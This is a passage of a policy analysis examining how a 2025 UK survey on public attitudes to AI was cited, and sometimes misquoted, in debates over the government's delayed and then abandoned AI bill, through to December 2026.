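The closest evidence is Diffusion's finding that people who favour regulation are more likely to vote and be politically active than those who do not. But Lundgren and Tallberg found that support for regulation increases with age, education and income, and older, better-educated and richer people are more likely to vote in general. Diffusion might therefore have found the same pattern even if AI had no effect on anyone's vote.

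## How was the survey used against the delay of the AI bill?

### The short bill and its first delays

Labour won the July 2024 election after pledging binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. Ministers softened the pledge in that month's King's Speech, which sets out a government's planned laws. They now promised to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for those developers, according to UKTN's *British public demands AI laws despite government's hands off approach, survey finds*.

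The government first planned a short bill that would have made companies hand over their models for testing by the AI Security Institute, the government body that examines advanced AI systems, according to Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*. Companies already work with the institute voluntarily. In March 2025 the law firm Lewis Silkin noted that the bill, originally expected at the end of 2024, would now arrive in the summer of 2025, "if at all".

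Ministers reportedly delayed the bill because they feared a hostile reaction from the new Trump administration and did not want to make Britain less attractive to AI companies. These reasons had little to do with British opinion. It is also unclear whether a finished bill existed. Computing quoted a senior Labour source who knew of "no hard proposals", and another source who suggested that officials had prepared a bill before Christmas.

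The survey came out on 25 March 2025, when the bill was already late. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's press release, Octavia Field Reid, an associate director there, said the government's "current inaction in legislating" was in "direct contrast to public concerns and a growing desire for regulation". Helen Margetts of the Alan Turing Institute said the findings showed the importance of the government's existing promise to fund regulators to build up their expertise in AI, and did not mention a new law. Her comment was much easier for ministers to accept than Field Reid's, because they had already agreed to do what she recommended.

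Trade journalists mostly followed Field Reid. UKTN reported that 72% would be more comfortable if "new laws" regulated AI, and Computer Weekly's *UK public expresses strong support for AI regulation* opened by saying that most people "say they want laws introduced". The survey question about comfort did not mention new laws or ask what people wanted. UKTN also gave the argument for waiting, that strict rules brought in too quickly might drive the industry away.

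### A wider bill, but later

By June 2025, ministers were planning a wider bill that would deal with copyright as well as safety. Tech Monitor reported that the bill would not be ready before the next King's Speech, which might not come until May 2026. The government was then in a standoff with the House of Lords over a separate data bill and the use of copyrighted work to train AI. A government source hoped to use the AI bill to "find a solution on copyright".

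Tech Monitor reported the survey alongside this news. It cited the 88% who thought the government should be able to halt AI products that pose severe risks, instead of the 72%, which is weaker evidence for a law.

On 21 July 2025, the science minister Lord Vallance told the Lords that the government was preparing a consultation on AI legislation, according to Hansard (2025), the official record of Parliament. He wanted existing regulators to deal with most AI systems but accepted that some aspects needed a general approach, and said it would be "very wrong to try to rush this". Almost a year later, the Labour peer Baroness Alexander was still asking when the consultation would start.

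### The survey in Parliament

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute cited the survey to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of 12 MPs and peers, on 29 October 2025. The transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2025), records him saying that 72% of people had named regulation as "the number one thing" that would increase their comfort. People did not rank the measures they ticked, so the survey does not show how many would have put laws first. Birtwistle also said that information about AI decisions was the next most popular answer, but it came third, behind a way to appeal to a human.

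Another witness, the doctor and broadcaster Kevin Fong, then attributed the 72% to an Oxford Internet Institute survey of more than 3,700 people, which he said had found agreement on the left and right. Fong seems to have merged two surveys. The 72% and the comparison of left and right come from the 2025 survey of 3,513 people, while the sample size he gave matches the Ipsos survey behind the Tony Blair Institute's study. Listeners could have concluded that two separate surveys had produced the same result.

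The government had described the scope of the promised bill as "tomorrow's models, not today's", and Birtwistle said in evidence that he expected it to be too narrow to manage the effects of systems such as ChatGPT. The institute was therefore using the survey to argue for a broader law than the one Labour had promised.

Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, wanted a broader law too. He had introduced his own AI bill in 2023 and again in March 2025, though bills from individual members rarely become law. On 17 November 2025 he asked when the government would publish its consultation and introduce a bill. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied that the government did not speculate about future sessions. "I cannot confirm the timing of any such Bill", she said, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025). She promised to keep Parliament informed about any consultations.

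Holmes then cited the survey, telling her that 72% "would feel more comfortable with AI were it specifically regulated", and asked if she agreed that the country needed a "cross-sector, cross-economy, right-sized AI regulation Bill right now". He had added the word "specifically", but the figure suited his proposal fairly well, because the answer people had ticked described rules for all AI technologies and he was asking for a law that covered every sector.

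### Ministers give up on a general bill

In early December 2025 Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, ruled out a "big all-encompassing bill" and said she preferred to identify particular areas that needed regulation. The Ada Lovelace Institute released its later poll the next day, according to *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates* (Hersey, 2025). Parker used both sets of results against Kendall's position, leading with the 72% and using the new poll for detail. She wrote that the public had "never wanted regulation more", which is a strong claim to base on a survey with only two waves.

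The King's Speech of May 2026 contained no AI bill. Ministers instead announced a regulating for growth bill, which would let businesses test new products in "sandboxes", controlled trials in which some of the usual rules do not apply. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, warned that after a successful trial, ministers might be able to disapply the law permanently.

Lord Holmes secured a debate on 4 June 2026 about the case for a cross-sector law. He quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute's view that the government's approach was "increasingly out of step with public attitudes" but did not name a survey (Hansard, 2026). The phrase probably refers to the institute's later poll, because Parker had used that poll to argue that the government's priorities and the public's were severely misaligned. Clement-Jones cited the later poll's finding that 89% supported an independent regulator. Neither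 peer's comments should count as a citation of the 2025 survey.

Clement-Jones called the bill "a manifesto commitment abandoned without explanation". Lord Watson, a Labour peer, also asked why ministers had dropped the commitment. The Conservative Lord Harper pressed Lloyd for an answer before the debate ended.

### The government's case

Lloyd replied that AI is a general-purpose technology, and that the regulators who already oversee each sector understand its risks best. The government therefore wanted to regulate most AI where organisations use it, rather than where companies develop it. In January 2026 it had asked 19 regulators to publish plans for enabling safe innovation with AI. In the main speech, Lloyd argued that a law was unnecessary, but did not mention the polls or directly answer the peers' argument that the public wanted one.

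The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had made a similar case to the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). He argued that existing laws on data protection, equality and human rights apply to AI as they do to other technologies, and that ministers could deal with specific gaps as they found them. For example, the Online Safety Act did not cover some chatbots, so the government had asked Parliament for powers to extend the Act to them.

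The AI Security Institute's work is the strongest part of this case, because the purpose of the short bill was to test models. Lloyd told the Lords that the institute had tested over 30 models and that Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards in response. If companies already cooperate, a law requiring them to submit their models might add little.

However, a company can stop cooperating. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) warned that voluntary arrangements do not guarantee access to models before release or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. Sector regulators also leave gaps. Holmes's usual example was recruitment, where AI can reject job applicants without their knowledge and no regulator is clearly responsible.

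Narayan's own evidence revealed another gap, in the checks made before an AI system is released. When Baroness Chakrabarti asked which regulators could block a dangerous system before anyone used it, Narayan pointed to the conditions that data law sets for automated decisions and said that most other regulators check compliance after release.

Some peers thought ministers were right to avoid a general law. Lord Young argued that big companies could afford compliance departments but small competitors could not. He also argued that Anthropic's decision to submit a model for testing showed that companies had commercial reasons to take safety seriously. Harper wanted a short law that gave existing regulators common principles, but opposed a single AI regulator.

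### International rules first

Andy Burnham became prime minister in the summer of 2026 and gave Narayan a seat at Cabinet meetings. On 14 September, the human rights committee published its report. According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), it wanted an AI bill that would:

- ban uses that are incompatible with human rights
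- require prior approval for some other high-risk systems
- place duties on companies throughout the supply chain, from developers to users
- create a single, independent AI regulator with powers to punish wrongdoing

Alex Sobel, who had attended the October hearing where Birtwistle cited the survey, now chaired the committee. But in the summary of its full report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the committee based its case on harms and gaps in the law and did not mention public opinion. It argued, for instance, that developers could too easily pass legal liability to the organisations that use their systems.

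Sobel also wanted to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that would far exceed human abilities. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the government rejected a ban when more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support one.

Ministers did not rule out legislation. Narayan (2026) wrote to a Commons committee on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". But *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that Narayan refused at Labour's conference to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He also argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop the most advanced language models in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told reporters that this overstated the law. A developer who trains on unlicensed work risks being sued by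 its owners, which is different from a ban.

At the United Nations in September, Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" for a single set of global standards, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Starting with global standards makes sense because American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models. But hours earlier, President Trump had told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in the technology. If British law has to wait for an agreement that includes the United States, it could be delayed for a long time.

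Britain could also act alone to some extent by setting conditions for products sold in its market. At the human rights committee's October hearing, the researcher Sarah Kiden said that Apple had changed its phone chargers to comply with European Union rules. Britain is a smaller market, though, so companies might be more willing to withhold a product from it.

Ten campaigners and researchers, including the heads of Big Brother Watch and Open Rights Group, wrote to Burnham on 17 November 2026 to ask for an AI bill based on human rights. Their letter, Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), contains no survey figures. The signatories claimed that the public, among others, demanded "transparency and accountability in the age of AI", and linked the word "public" to the 2025 survey's website. The survey supports that claim well, because most respondents wanted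 information about AI decisions and a way to appeal against them. For the claim that the public supports AI regulation, the signatories linked to a YouGov article instead.

The signatories also complained that the government had missed its deadline for answering the human rights committee. The government replied on 20 November, and Business Quarter reports that ministers again stressed the role of existing specialist regulators. The complaint was therefore out of date when Open Rights Group posted the letter on 1 December, but the signatories' main demand was still unmet.

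On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, made up of senior MPs, that humans must remain in control of AI. He read out a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned that AI could advance "faster than the ability to oversee and control" it, according to a transcript published by Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Burnham proposed four principles:

- people can control AI and step in when it goes wrong
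- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- developers build AI for good purposes and keep it away from people who would misuse it

Burnham wants the G20 group of major economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on these principles during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham. When MPs asked about an AI bill, Burnham indicated that international principles should come first. But he also accepted, according to Business Quarter, that governments might need to introduce safeguards before the G20 summit in November 2027. On 2 December there was still no timetable for a bill.

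### Which law does the survey support?

Campaigners and peers used the survey to criticise the delay, but they were not all asking for the law that ministers had delayed. The three main proposals were very different:

| Proposal | What it would do | Closest evidence in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's short bill | Make developers of powerful models submit them for testing | Support for a power to get safety information from developers |
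| Lord Holmes's proposal | Set common principles for AI in every sector | The 72% who ticked rules for all AI |
| Human rights committee's bill | Ban some uses, put duties on the whole supply chain and create a single regulator | The 72%, support for a power to stop harmful products, and concern about policing and welfare |

The short bill is the worst match for the survey, because even if Parliament had passed the bill in 2024, police forces could have kept using facial recognition and benefits offices could have kept using AI to assess claims. The bill's delay therefore cannot explain why the law does little about such uses.

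The powers question fits the short bill better, because getting safety information from developers was close to the bill's purpose. But the most popular power, supported by 88%, was for the government or regulators to be able to stop a dangerous product, and press accounts of the short bill describe testing without mentioning a power to withdraw products. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of powers to restrict or halt the deployment of AI among ten gaps in British safety arrangements. The powers question is therefore the campaigners' best evidence that the public wants something the law does not provide, although they usually led with the 72%.

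The survey cannot settle the disagreement about a single regulator. The question about powers referred to "the government or regulators", so respondents could have been thinking of a new body or of the existing ones. They could choose "an independent regulator" in the question about responsibility, but the institutes did not ask whether it should cover every sector. Lloyd and the human rights committee could both quote these answers in support of their plans.

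### Would people reject AI without a new law?

Field Reid also warned that the gap between policy and public expectations created "a risk of backlash", particularly among minority groups, and that this would slow the adoption of AI. The institutes did not test this forecast in the survey. They did not ask whether people would stop using AI, or protest against it, if Parliament passed no law.

People can adopt a technology that worries them, and the figures on use since then do not suggest that they are staying away from AI. Although the samples differed, the share who had used a large language model seems to have risen from 40% in the 2025 survey to 58% in the 2026 Ipsos study, with no AI law passed in between.

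A backlash seems more likely where people have no choice. Someone who distrusts a chatbot can avoid it, but a benefits claimant cannot opt out of the system that assesses the claim. In such cases, low trust would probably lead to complaints, court cases or political opposition rather than low use. Black respondents were much more worried than the general public about facial recognition in policing, which makes Field Reid's warning about minority groups plausible. But this is an argument for rules on policing, which the short bill would not have provided.

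Parker offered more direct evidence about adoption, citing a study in which a large majority of GPs saw the lack of regulatory oversight as a barrier to using AI. She also wrote that many police forces had lacked the confidence to use newer biometric technology without clear rules, and that major insurers wanted to exclude AI risks from their policies. These examples show organisations' fear of liability rather than public distrust, but they suggest that missing rules can slow adoption.

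They do not show that Britain needs one general law. Clear guidance might reassure GPs, and by December 2025 the government was already consulting on a legal framework for police use of biometrics. Such measures are close to Kendall's plan to regulate particular areas.

Ministers agree with the campaigners that public trust in AI matters. Narayan told the human rights committee that Britain would benefit from AI "only if people adopt it with trust". He thought the AI Security Institute, existing regulators and quick action on specific harms could build that trust, while the campaigners thought it required a new law.
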